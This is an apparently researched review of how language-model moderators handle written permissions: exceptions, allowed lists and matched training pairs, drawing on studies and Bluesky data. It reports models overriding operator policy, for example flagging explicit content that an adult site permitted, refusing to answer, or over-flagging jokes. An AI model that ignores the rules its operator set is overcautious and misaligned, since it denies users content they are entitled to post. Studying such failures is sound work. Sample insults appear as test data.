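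| Examples in the prompt | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections, labels only | 20.3% | 88.3% |
| Mastodon posts, labels only | 22.4% | 83.6% |
| Mastodon posts, labels and reasons | 1.9% | 80.0% |

Examples from the same platform, by themselves, made both kinds of error slightly more common. Adding reasons cut the false positive rate by more than 90%. The model wrongly flagged about 370 fewer posts and missed about 43 more harmful ones, which is a large net improvement for a platform that considers the two errors equally bad.

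The false positive rates without reasons are higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. To get enough harmful posts, the researchers ran Llama with 48 examples on 15,000 random posts, then drew half of the test set from the 16% that it flagged. The test set therefore contains unusually many posts that this model tends to misjudge. Weighting the two halves by their original sizes lowers the 20.3% to roughly 5%. The categories are also broader than offensive speech. Only 259 of the harmful posts were classed as toxic, while 755 were classed as negative, a label that includes sadness and frustration.

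The reasons in the examples may not account for all of the improvement either. In the version with reasons, the model also had to write its own reason before labelling each post. The Google study provides weak evidence that this step matters. Thomas and colleagues added keywords to their hand-picked examples to point out what was wrong with the violating comments, but the model still answered with a single word. The larger model then caught slightly more harassment, and its false positive rate rose from 22.2% to 23.8%. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Asking Llama to write a reason for each Mastodon post, while showing it examples with labels only, would separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of reasoning first.

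## Experiments that state in the policy what is allowed

A permitted-content definition states in a sentence or two the rule that a labelled example of a permitted post only illustrates. The definition can also cover posts that no example resembles. But it only helps if the model follows it, and a loosely worded definition may also permit abuse.

### Three ways to write a permission

An operator can attach an exception to a prohibition, as in "Do not insult other members, except to tease them about their jokes." An exception applies only to the rule it is attached to. Chance and Chang added an exception of this kind, a sentence about reclaimed language, to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy.

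A separate list of allowed content can apply to several prohibitions at once. But a post may match both the list and a prohibition, so the policy also needs a rule for which takes priority.

The broadest permission is a default: "Anything this policy does not prohibit is allowed." This settles doubtful cases in favour of the person posting, but it doesn't protect a harmless post that fits the literal wording of a prohibition.

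Suppose a comedy forum gives a language model three versions of the policy below. The first has only the prohibitions, the second adds part B, and the third adds parts B and C.

```
PROHIBITED
- Insulting another member.
- Contempt for people because of their race, religion, sex,
  sexual orientation, disability or age.

The policy's "[B] ALLOWED" section permits jokes at one's own expense, quoting an insult to mock or criticise it, and teasing members about their jokes.

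[C] EXAMPLES
Allowed:    "My boss says old people can't do stand-up.
             He can't do spreadsheets."
Prohibited: "My boss says old people can't do stand-up,
             and he's right."
Allowed:    "Tom, your puns need a health warning."
Prohibited: "Tom, your puns are decent for a pensioner. Kidding!"
```

A careful human reader would probably reach these verdicts on four posts:

| Post | Prohibitions only | With allowed list | With list and examples |
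|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so old my first joke was in Latin." | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| "A heckler told me women can't tell jokes. He'd paid to hear mine." | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Dave, I've heard funnier shopping lists." | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| "Priya, that set was good for a woman. Only teasing!" | Prohibited | Unclear | Prohibited |

The prohibitions alone don't make clear whether the posts about Latin and the heckler are allowed. The Latin post is a joke about being old, which might count as contempt for old people, and the heckler's remark is contemptuous even though the comedian is mocking it. Under the list of what is allowed, both posts are permitted. Neither clearly breaks a rule, so a default of allowing unclear cases would probably permit them too.

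The remark to Dave insults a member, so a default would not permit it. The allowed list permits it by changing the forum's rules, so a model that stops flagging such posts is following a new rule rather than recognizing jokes better.

The remark to Priya shows how a permission can create a loophole. Permission to tease must override the ban on insulting members to have any effect, but the list leaves unclear whether it also overrides the ban on contempt. The forum could close the loophole by writing the permission as an exception only to the ban on insults. The last pair of examples also helps close it, since both posts tease Tom about his puns but only the prohibited one mentions his age.

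### What practitioners recommend

OpenAI wrote its guide to gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, an organisation that provides open-source tools for online safety. The recommended template has a section for content that violates the policy, a section for safe content, and four to six short examples near the boundary, with both labels included. To reduce false positives, the guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually". It also recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a person. Its sample spam policy lists allowed content that merely looks like spam, including "HeLLo CLICK here FAST."

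Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) gave similar advice earlier, in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. Dave Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti had led Facebook's civic integrity team. They compare a policy to a series of sieves, because once a post fits one category, the model tends not to consider the later ones. They therefore suggest that policies for most platforms describe allowed content first, since most posts are allowed, and that each category list its exclusions before its inclusions. Their sample hate-speech policy begins with a category for non-hateful text and tells the model to stop there if the post fits.

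This advice comes from people with long experience, but neither guide includes a comparison of the same policy with and without its section on allowed content. Putting permissions first could also make a loophole worse, because a model might stop at "teasing members about their jokes" and never check whether the remark to Priya was sexist.

The content moderation guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows what can happen when a policy adds detail only about what is prohibited. The guide's sample list of allowed comments includes "It is a great time to invest in gold!" Claude passes this comment when the prompt only names the unsafe categories, one of which is specialised advice, but flags it when the prompt defines that category as including financial advice. The guide presents this as the definition taking effect, but the prompt does not state that the platform wanted to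 allow the comment.

### Exceptions in definitions of hate speech

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of an exception. It collects 20 definitions from research papers, platforms, official documents and chatbots, and breaks them into 14 components. The four basic components are a form of communication, a target, hostile content, and a link to characteristics that the target shares with a group. Another four spell these out, for instance by listing race and religion. The remaining six add something new, such as the consequences of hate speech, its implicit forms, or exceptions. By the paper's count, only Facebook's definition includes an exception.

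Melis and colleagues then built new definitions from interchangeable pieces of text, so that two definitions could differ in only one piece. One piece was an exception stating that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, even if they are offensive. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL on 3,901 items from each of three collections. About 68% of the items were hateful.

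One collection, the set of short test sentences called HateCheck, allowed a closer look at the errors. The first figure in the table is how often the model flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and insults aimed at individuals. The second is how often it missed hateful sentences that were phrased indirectly. All the definitions in the table also list characteristics such as race and religion.

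| Model | No definition | Definition mentioning implicit hate | Definition with exception | Definition with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 48% / 1.7% | 67% / 0.4% | 54% / 1.6% | 60% / 1.6% |
| Mistral | 35% / 19% | 28% / 16% | 23% / 27% | 26% / 22% |
| Flan-T5 | 58% / 14% | 49% / 13% | 47% / 15% | 48% / 14% |

The definition mentioning implicit hate and the one containing both components differ only in the exception, so comparing them shows its effect most clearly. Adding the exception cut wrong flags by 6.9 percentage points for Llama, 2.3 for Mistral and 0.9 for Flan-T5. It also raised the share of missed hate by 1.3, 6.1 and 0.5 points, respectively. The objection that permissions let abuse through is therefore correct for all three models here, but the increase was small for Llama and large for Mistral.

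Across the three collections, each model was tested with twelve pairs of definitions that differed only in whether they included the exception. Adding it lowered Mistral's F1, averaged over the two classes, in all twelve pairs and raised Llama's in ten. Flan-T5's changed by less than one point in every pair. On HateCheck, Llama tended to flag too much and Mistral too little, so the exception seems to raise the threshold for flagging, which helps a model that is too strict and harms one that is already too lenient.

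Llama wrongly flagged the fewest misleading sentences when it was given no definition. The exception undid only part of the over-flagging that the rest of the definition had caused. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama's training data included HateCheck, which may have improved its result without a definition. The exception also made Llama's answers less stable. On one of the other collections, it gave the same answer in all three runs for 88% of items without the exception and 83% with it.

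A more specific permission might have worked better. Averaged across all the definitions, the models flagged between 77% and 94% of the sentences that quoted hate to denounce it, but none of the definitions explicitly allowed quotation. A platform would want some of the other supposed errors, such as flagging "She ought to be executed", which HateCheck labels harmless because it targets an individual.

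*The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, also uses HateCheck sentences. It compares a definition that states only what counts as hate speech with one that also states what does not. Both definitions express the same criteria, so the correct labels are the same.

| Model | False positive rate, no definition | Inclusions only | Inclusions and exclusions |
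|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 60.3% | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.4% | 77.4% | 78.1% |

The exclusions made little difference to either model. A broad definition from Croatian law had a larger effect on Qwen, lowering its false positive rate from 66.0% to 55.6%, while Meta's long platform policy raised it to 69.9%. Bunovska relabelled the sentences to fit each definition, so the baselines differ. Still, rewriting a prohibition may reduce false positives as much as adding a permission, at least with models this small.

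### Rules that permit insults

Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested rules that depart much further from ordinary moderation than an exception about personality traits does. They wrote four rule sets, for a news livestream, an esports chat, a shopping site and a coding forum, and asked more than 20 models to judge 2,000 texts under each.

Every rule combines an action, such as insult or hate, with a target, such as religion or gender, and marks the combination as permitted or forbidden. The prompt adds a default that anything not explicitly forbidden is allowed. For example, the shopping site's rules forbid all insults. The esports chat's rules allow players to insult each other, but not on the basis of gender. They also forbid hate based on religion or sexual orientation and discrimination based on disability.

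Six of the models had these F1 scores:

| Model | News | Esports | Shopping | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The models did best on the shopping site's rules, which resemble ordinary moderation rules. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping site and 0.51 in the esports chat. Dong and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models react to offensive words even when the rules permit them.

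The difference in base rates could by itself produce much of this drop. According to the published label counts, between 591 and 1,400 of the 2,000 texts break the shopping rules, but fewer than 500 break the esports rules. Suppose the true numbers are 1,000 and 400, and a classifier follows both sets of rules equally well, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%. Its precision would be 82% on the shopping site but only 53% in the esports chat.

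Individual verdicts are better evidence that models sometimes ignore a permission. The news rules permit insults, but GPT-4o mini flagged a crude insult to a woman on the grounds that the rules did not permit it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed the same text and cited the permission. Under rules that permit prejudice about age, DeepSeek-R1 flagged a jibe that a millennial can only deal with people by phone, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed it. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the error occurs.

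Dong and colleagues do not report recall, the share of violations the models caught under the permissive default, but it can be estimated from F1 and precision. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average F1 of 0.60 and an average precision of 0.44, which implies a recall above 90%. It missed few violations, but more than half of the texts it flagged were permitted. Kimi K2 had the same precision but an average F1 of 0.53, which implies a recall of only about 70%. Every version of the prompt included the default and the permissions, so the test cannot show whether they changed either kind of error.

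Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised F1 by 0.03 on average. One was an insult labelled safe because the rules permitted insults. The gain was largest for the coding forum, at 0.07, and was only about 0.02 for the esports chat. Letting the model reason first raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

The reference labels also came largely from language models. DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o labelled the texts, and people decided only the cases on which all three disagreed. Those three models were among those tested, which may have raised their scores.

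### A looser rule about rude words

A platform may want to tolerate an occasional swear word without permitting insults in general. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, included such a rule among three that they gave to models one at a time. Each rule states both what is unsafe and what is safe:

- **Appearance:** offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are unsafe if they are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, and safe if they are mild, brief or incidental.
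- **Intent:** a text is unsafe if the author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, and safe otherwise.
- **Demonstration:** a text is unsafe if it gives practical instructions for harmful behaviour, and safe if it only requests, reports or condemns it.

Zhang, Peng and Loftin made the appearance rule looser than the usual rules on profanity to test whether models would apply the written rule or a stricter standard learned in training. To get reference labels, they had GPT-4.1, which was not shown the rules, score each text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as the strength of its sensitive wording. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. Under the appearance rule, for instance, a text was labelled unsafe if its wording scored above 2. Five people checked 200 texts, and their majority verdict matched the labels in 82% of cases for appearance, 84% for intent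 and 98% for demonstration.

On 20,000 comments from Civil Comments, the models did as follows:

| Model | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: recall | Intent: accuracy | Intent: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 91% | 92% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 94% | 91% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 92% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 83% | 75% | 52% |

These figures put a lower limit on over-flagging. Accuracy is a weighted average of recall and the share of safe comments that the model passes, so that share must be lower than accuracy when recall is higher, as it is under the appearance rule. GPT-5.2 therefore flagged more than 37% of the comments that the looser rule allowed, and Gemini more than 43%. Texts in the study's four collections that at least one model wrongly flagged include the saying "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" and a complaint that a film was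 "a load of shite".

Some of these errors may come from the labels or the wording of the rule. "Mild" and "incidental" are open to interpretation, and pairs of human annotators agreed about appearance only 70% of the time. The models also did much better on a collection from OpenAI, with 81% to 86% accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Loftin did not test a stricter version of the same rule, so their results don't show how much the looser wording changed the models' decisions.

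The results for the intent rule give more support to the objection that permissions let abuse through. The rule allows jokes and quotations unless the author means harm. Under it, GPT-5.2 missed two thirds of the violations in Civil Comments and Gemini missed three quarters, though they missed only 10% and 20% in the OpenAI collection. The missed texts include hostile generalisations about Somali refugees. Such remarks express contempt but don't clearly encourage any harmful "behaviour", the word the rule uses. A forum that permits everything except harmful intent may therefore let through a cruel joke that contains no threat.

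Models also had trouble switching between rules. Llama flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under the demonstration rule, which states that a mere request is safe. ToxicChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, includes texts for which the intent and demonstration rules require opposite verdicts. No model got both verdicts right for more than 17% of these texts. Many of the texts concern dangerous requests rather than jokes, so the failure rate for a comedy forum could be quite different.

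### When the model overrides the policy

A clearer permission may sometimes make no difference. An undated Anthropic guide warns that Claude may flag content it considers particularly dangerous regardless of the prompt. In the guide's example, an adult website permits explicit sexual content and tells Claude not to flag it, but Claude flags it anyway. The guide's cost estimates use Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current models may behave differently. Friendly teasing is also much less likely than explicit sex to conflict with a provider's own rules.

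Other models fail to return a verdict. Dong and colleagues excluded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because it gave no usable answer for about 94% of the texts under the news, esports and shopping rules. Under the coding rules, it failed on 33% of the same texts, so the policy also affected whether the model answered. The larger gpt-oss-120b failed on 13% to 46%. Dong and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI built from gpt-oss.

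An operator can look for overrides by asking the model which part of the policy it applied. Majumdar and colleagues had models quote the passages of Bluesky's policy that supported each verdict, including verdicts that a post was allowed. A model that flags the remark to Dave and quotes only the ban on insults may have overlooked the permission to tease. But the models in that study quoted the policy after giving their verdicts, so a fitting quotation doesn't prove that the passage determined the verdict. An operator can check more directly by removing the permission and running the same post again.

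## Training classifiers on permitted content

A model can fail to apply a permission stated in its prompt, even when it repeats the wording. A developer can instead train the model on thousands of labelled examples that reflect the permission. Most research on this method concerns dangerous requests to chatbots, such as questions about chemical weapons, so it is only indirectly relevant to jokes and insults.

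### From a written list to labelled examples

Few platforms have many labelled examples of everything they allow. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a language model to write such examples. They started from a "constitution", a written list of prohibited and permitted categories. For a classifier that blocks help with chemical weapons, the prohibited list covered acquiring and producing restricted chemicals, and the permitted list covered topics such as school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.

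For each category, a model meant not to refuse wrote requests and replies. Another model filtered out any refusals, and the researchers made more examples by paraphrasing and translating the texts. They then trained one classifier to read users' messages and another to read the chatbot's replies. They also trained both on a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text.

A forum could do the same for a rule against contempt for old people:

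| Kind of example | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | "Pensioners shouldn't be let near a cash machine." | Prohibited |
| Boundary example | "My bank thinks pensioners can't use cash machines. I'm 74 and I programmed theirs." | Allowed |
| Ordinary harmless text | "The Leeds bus goes at ten past." | Allowed |

A classifier trained only on violations and bus times can tell them apart by the word "pensioners", but it would then flag the programmer's joke. With enough boundary examples in the training data, relying on that word causes errors, so the classifier has to use something else, such as whether the writer shares the bank's opinion.

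Some of Anthropic's permitted categories deliberately reuse the vocabulary of the prohibited ones. The prohibited list mentions release systems for a weapon, and the permitted list includes release systems for a computer program. The permitted list also contains harms that other rules would cover, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons.

Examples of permitted content can be too close to the boundary with prohibited content. An automated process for inventing attacks also produced supposedly benign requests, but these resembled the prohibited categories so closely that they made the training data noisier. Sharma and colleagues therefore did not use the process's output to train the later classifiers. Similarly, a joke that half of a forum's moderators would remove is a poor example of what the forum allows.

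### What happened without the permitted categories

The researchers measured the effect of the permitted categories by training classifiers without the texts generated from those categories, while keeping the fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the generated texts improved robustness, the ability to block attempts to obtain dangerous information, by over 40%.

Training on harmless text can help a classifier catch more harm because it allows a lower threshold without more false positives. For their main system, Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on several sets of mostly harmless queries below fixed limits. Suppose a forum accepts false flags on 1% of harmless posts. If its classifier scores 1% of them above 0.9, the threshold has to be 0.9, and an insult that scores 0.8 gets through. Training on permitted jokes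 might lower the scores of harmless posts so that only 1% exceed 0.6. The forum could then lower its threshold to 0.6 and catch the insult with the same false positive rate.

The gain therefore reflects better separation, and an operator could use it to reduce false flags instead. But the experiment doesn't show that boundary examples are better than the same amount of ordinary harmless text. The pool of ordinary harmless text stayed the same size, so adding the permitted categories also increased the amount of harmless training text. The researchers found elsewhere that more training data improved performance.

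A second experiment removed one group of permitted categories at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harms unrelated to chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the reply classifier, and no single group mattered most for both. Examples far from the boundary between permitted and prohibited content evidently help too.

There is less direct evidence about false flags. In preliminary experiments, the researchers reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that a classifier flagged too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining, but they give no figures. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, and a later version refused about 1.74%. The researchers had extended the permitted list between the two versions, but they had also changed the thresholds, the training settings and the amount of data, so the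 drop can't be attributed to the list alone.

The list did not prevent errors on difficult permitted material. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness, so some of these false flags probably came from a limited ability to process the chemistry.

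The researchers also tried prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with labeled examples instead of training a classifier. They chose items that the model had misjudged without examples, and alternated equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. With more examples, the model generally caught more harmful content at a fixed false positive rate, but it still did worse than a smaller trained classifier. Because the two kinds of example always appeared in equal numbers, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the harmless ones.

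Classifiers built on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained only to predict text did better than those built on a version trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the later training had given the model its own idea of harm, for instance that any discussion of explosives is harmful, which conflicted with the written list. Further training to be helpful regardless of harm did not restore performance. Comparing versions of one model gives better evidence on whether safety training causes over-flagging than comparing unrelated models, but these results measure how well a model learns a new rule, not how often it flags jokes.

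### Fewer refusals in the later version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that flagged 0.05% of Claude's traffic over a month. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, which had raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals.

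The drop is much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. Their version of the older design, which classified requests and replies separately, refused 0.073% of traffic, and the new system refused about a third less. A version that classified each reply together with the user's request refused 0.038%, roughly half as much as the older design. The new system refused slightly more than this version but used far less compute, because a lightweight first check passed only about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier.

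Context is a plausible reason for the improvement, although the two designs also used different models. Better examples of permitted content are unlikely to be the reason, because targeted examples near the boundary appear in both documents only as an idea for future work.

### Matched pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by Astroware AI on its own guard model, describes a model built around boundary examples. The model's constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each prohibited one has a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a different purpose. For example, a request for help with arson and a question about a fire investigation might both contain the word "accelerant". The permitted side also includes figurative uses, such as "kill it in the market".

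The training data contain about 1.26 million records, of which 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but near a boundary, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless requests. The boundary records are meant to stop the model from flagging requests like the fire investigator's, and the ordinary ones are meant to stop it from flagging requests that resemble nothing prohibited.

Across seven collections of prompts, the smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. It had a higher average F1 than any other open guard model in the comparison, including one with 27 billion parameters. The report gives the larger HaloGuard model's false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another, so it is unclear whether the extra size reduced over-flagging.

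These results don't show that the matched pairs work. The other guards differ from HaloGuard in their base models, training data and definitions of harm, and the report doesn't compare HaloGuard with a version trained without the boundary records. HaloGuard may also have had an advantage because its training data drew on the published training portions of several of the test collections.

The closest thing to a test of permitted data was accidental. An early design translated only the harmful records into other languages, so the classifier treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adding harmless translations reduced the problem but did not remove it. On a multilingual test, the finished smaller model flagged 22.1% of harmless English prompts and 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages. The 4.3% average is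 therefore a poor guide to how the model performs on other tests, even in English.

Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its models' errors and decided that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless prompts with wrong labels, including a request for a joke about men. Correcting those labels lowers the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%, but the correction is not independent because Astroware judged the prompts by its own constitution. The company attributed only 3% of the false positives to wrong labels and accepted nearly all the rest as real errors.

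An older experiment on hate speech compared training with and without matched pairs, and the results were mixed. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) replaced part of the ordinary training data with posts that people had edited as little as possible to reverse the label. They then tested the classifiers on texts that mostly mention social groups. The results below are for BERT, a small language model. Each cell shows the false positive rate, then the share of violations missed.

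| Test | Original posts only | With edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% / 44% | 43% / 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% / 35% | 8% / 13% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% / 64% | 37% / 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% / 57% | 49% / 41% |

For hate speech on HateCheck, the classifier flagged far fewer harmless posts and missed far fewer violations, so it had become better at telling the two apart. In the other three tests, it missed fewer violations but flagged more harmless posts.

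The sexism results fit poorly with the advice to prefer boundary examples. In that experiment, all the edited posts were harmless versions of sexist ones, and they replaced half of the harmless training data. But the classifier then flagged more harmless tweets than before.

The kind of edit may explain this. If an editor makes "Women are terrible drivers" harmless by changing "women" to "some people", the pair teaches the classifier that "women" signals sexism, because nothing else differs. A better pair would keep the word in both sentences, as in "Women are terrible drivers" and "Women are not terrible drivers". Sen and colleagues found that classifiers trained only on edits to identity words tended to have the highest false positive rates. For hate speech, mixing in other edits, such as adding a negation, reduced false positives without lowering F1. HaloGuard's pairs avoid the problem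 in principle, because they keep the sensitive words on both sides.

### The same post under different policies

Matched pairs teach a model one fixed boundary, but platforms draw the boundary in different places. In *CoPE*, Samidh Chakrabarti, Dave Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to follow whichever policy it receives. It outputs 1 or 0 to show whether a post breaks the policy. Chakrabarti and Willner, who now work at the company Zentropi, had earlier recommended describing allowed content first.

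Each training item consists of a policy, a post and a label. The researchers wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech and harassment, and then two kinds of variation. They made some policies more permissive by adding exceptions or removing prohibitions, and others stricter by doing the reverse. For some subjects they also made small changes, such as removing one group from the list of protected ones. They call the method contradictory example training, because the same post can have opposite labels under different policies:

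| Policy | Post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| No insults. | "Your chilli tastes like a wet dog." | Prohibited |
| No insults, except about the food. | "Your chilli tastes like a wet dog." | Allowed |

A model that relies on its existing standard of rudeness gives both items the same answer and gets one wrong. To get both right, it has to apply the exception, which many models failed to do when researchers prompted them with permissive policies.

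On policies and posts kept out of training, the model did as follows:

| Test | CoPE: precision / recall | GPT-4o: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, the researchers' own set | 89% / 93% | 97% / 78% |
| Hate speech, Ethos collection | 80% / 88% | 91% / 78% |
| Toxicity | 93% / 87% | 64% / 89% |
| Harassment | 69% / 78% | 100% / 17% |

The published figures don't include false positive rates, but precision and recall give the number of false flags per violation. For every 100 toxic posts in the test, CoPE wrongly flagged about 7 harmless ones and GPT-4o about 50. The two models caught almost the same share of the toxic posts, so CoPE was clearly better at telling toxic posts from harmless ones. CoPE was the more restrictive model on the researchers' own hate-speech set, where it wrongly flagged about 11 posts per 100 violations and GPT-4o only about 2, but GPT-4o missed three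 times as many violations.

Chakrabarti and colleagues did not train a second model on the same posts without the contradictory labels, so the advantage could come partly from cleaner data or from practice on the same subjects. The results show that a small trained model can apply unfamiliar variations of a policy well, but they do not show that the contradictory labels are the reason.

The method also needs policies that readers apply in nearly the same way. The researchers had an AI tool label posts under two wordings of each policy, reviewed the disagreements and revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They deliberately left out rules that depend on an author's intent, including many that a platform would need for irony and friendly teasing.

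### When the same words can be right or wrong

Results on dangerous requests apply best to offensive speech when the text itself shows why a post is allowed, as it often does with quotation, idiom and self-mockery. A developer can write permitted categories and matched pairs for each of these.

In in-group speech, a harmless post and a harmful one can have identical wording. Suppose the training data contain 100 posts that read "Morning, you old crones". Seventy come from friends of the same age and are labelled "allowed", and thirty come from hostile strangers and are labelled "prohibited". If the classifier sees only the text, the best score it can learn for all of them is 0.3, the proportion labelled "prohibited". It will therefore allow all 100 at a threshold of 0.5 and flag all 100 at a threshold of 0.2. Adding more permitted examples lowers the score for friends and strangers alike,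 which has the same effect as raising the threshold.

*HaloGuard 1.0* excludes standalone insults and hate speech from its model's scope because they don't ask a chatbot to do anything. Covering them would, according to the report, require new categories, training data and tests.

Dorn and colleagues point out that whether a slur counts as reclaimed depends partly on who is judging. A model that generates training data from the category "friendly use of a slur" would therefore have to choose labels for examples on which readers disagree. It might also produce only obvious cases, full of hearts and exclamation marks, and leave out the dry greetings that classifiers get wrong.

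Training on real posts by community members could reduce over-flagging. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) argues that classifiers trained mostly on outsiders' uses of slurs may overgeneralise from them and neglect in-group use, which is a reasonable explanation for the problem. However, posts that reclaim slurs are scarce. In the MultiPRIDE competition on reclaimed LGBTQ slurs, only 207 of the 1,086 Italian training tweets and 133 of the 876 Spanish ones were reclaimed uses.

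Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to make better use of information about the speaker. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 to label whether each tweet and its author's profile suggested that the author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ community. They then trained a small model to predict these labels and combined it with a classifier of reclaimed slurs. The combination had an F1 score, averaged over the two classes, of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish. An ordinary classifier given the same tweets and profiles scored 0.90 and 0.67, but the differences were not statistically significant.

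One likely reason is that belonging to a community does not determine how somebody uses a word. DeepSeek found signs of affiliation in about 40% of the tweets, roughly twice the share of reclaimed uses in Italian and nearly three times the share in Spanish. It also guessed affiliation from text the ordinary classifier already had, so the extra model could add little new information.

CoPE's method suggests a more promising experiment. Its contradictory labels are learnable because the policy that explains them is part of the input. A developer could do the same with the relationship between the people involved:

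| Context supplied by the platform | Post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The two accounts have exchanged friendly messages for years. | "Morning, you old crones." | Allowed |
| The sender has no connection to the recipients, who have blocked two of the sender's other accounts. | "Morning, you old crones." | Prohibited |

Such training would use facts about the conversation, and the classifier would not need to predict anyone's identity. None of these studies tried it. A fair test would include long-standing friends who have fallen out and strangers who are kind to each other, since a model could otherwise learn to allow everything between friends and flag everything from strangers.

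## Evidence from posts and moderation decisions on live platforms

Researchers chose many of the posts in the earlier experiments because they were offensive or looked offensive. On a real platform nearly every post is harmless, and human moderators have already ruled on some of the difficult ones. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, publishes its users' posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them, so outsiders can study both.

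### Four thousand posts from Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues used these records to build ModerationBench, a collection of about 4,000 posts from 2025 that they presented in September 2026. It has four sets:

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from everything users posted | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts with a Bluesky label, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
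| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified organisations, such as news media and universities | 0% |

"Harmful" here means that a post deserves one of Bluesky's labels, a much broader category than "offensive". Six of the nine labels concern sexual or graphic material, and software applies most of them within seconds. Human moderators apply the three labels for offensive speech: "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". Bluesky's definition of "rude" covers crude or disrespectful comments that serve no constructive purpose, and the app hides posts labelled "rude" by default.

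Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled disagreements. They first labelled 100 trial posts and agreed on rules for difficult cases. Humour, clearly labelled parody and strong language not aimed at anyone counted as safe. They judged each post without the conversation around it.

The missing conversation matters most for rudeness. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement by label for what appear to be the same 1,000 moderated posts. The annotators agreed with 89% of the "threat" labels, 67% of the "intolerant" labels and only 51% of the "rude" labels. Of the 112 posts labelled "rude", 109 were replies. Bluesky's moderators may have read the earlier posts in the conversation, so some of these posts may be real insults that look harmless in isolation. Others may be friendly or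 justified remarks that the moderators misjudged.

Those three labels account for about 104 of the 163 moderated posts that the annotators considered harmless. The set is therefore a useful source of boundary examples, although the right answer is often in doubt. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model in the study, flagged roughly two thirds of the 163. These flags were mistakes by the annotators' standard, but Bluesky's moderation service, whether software or a person, had also labeled each of those posts.

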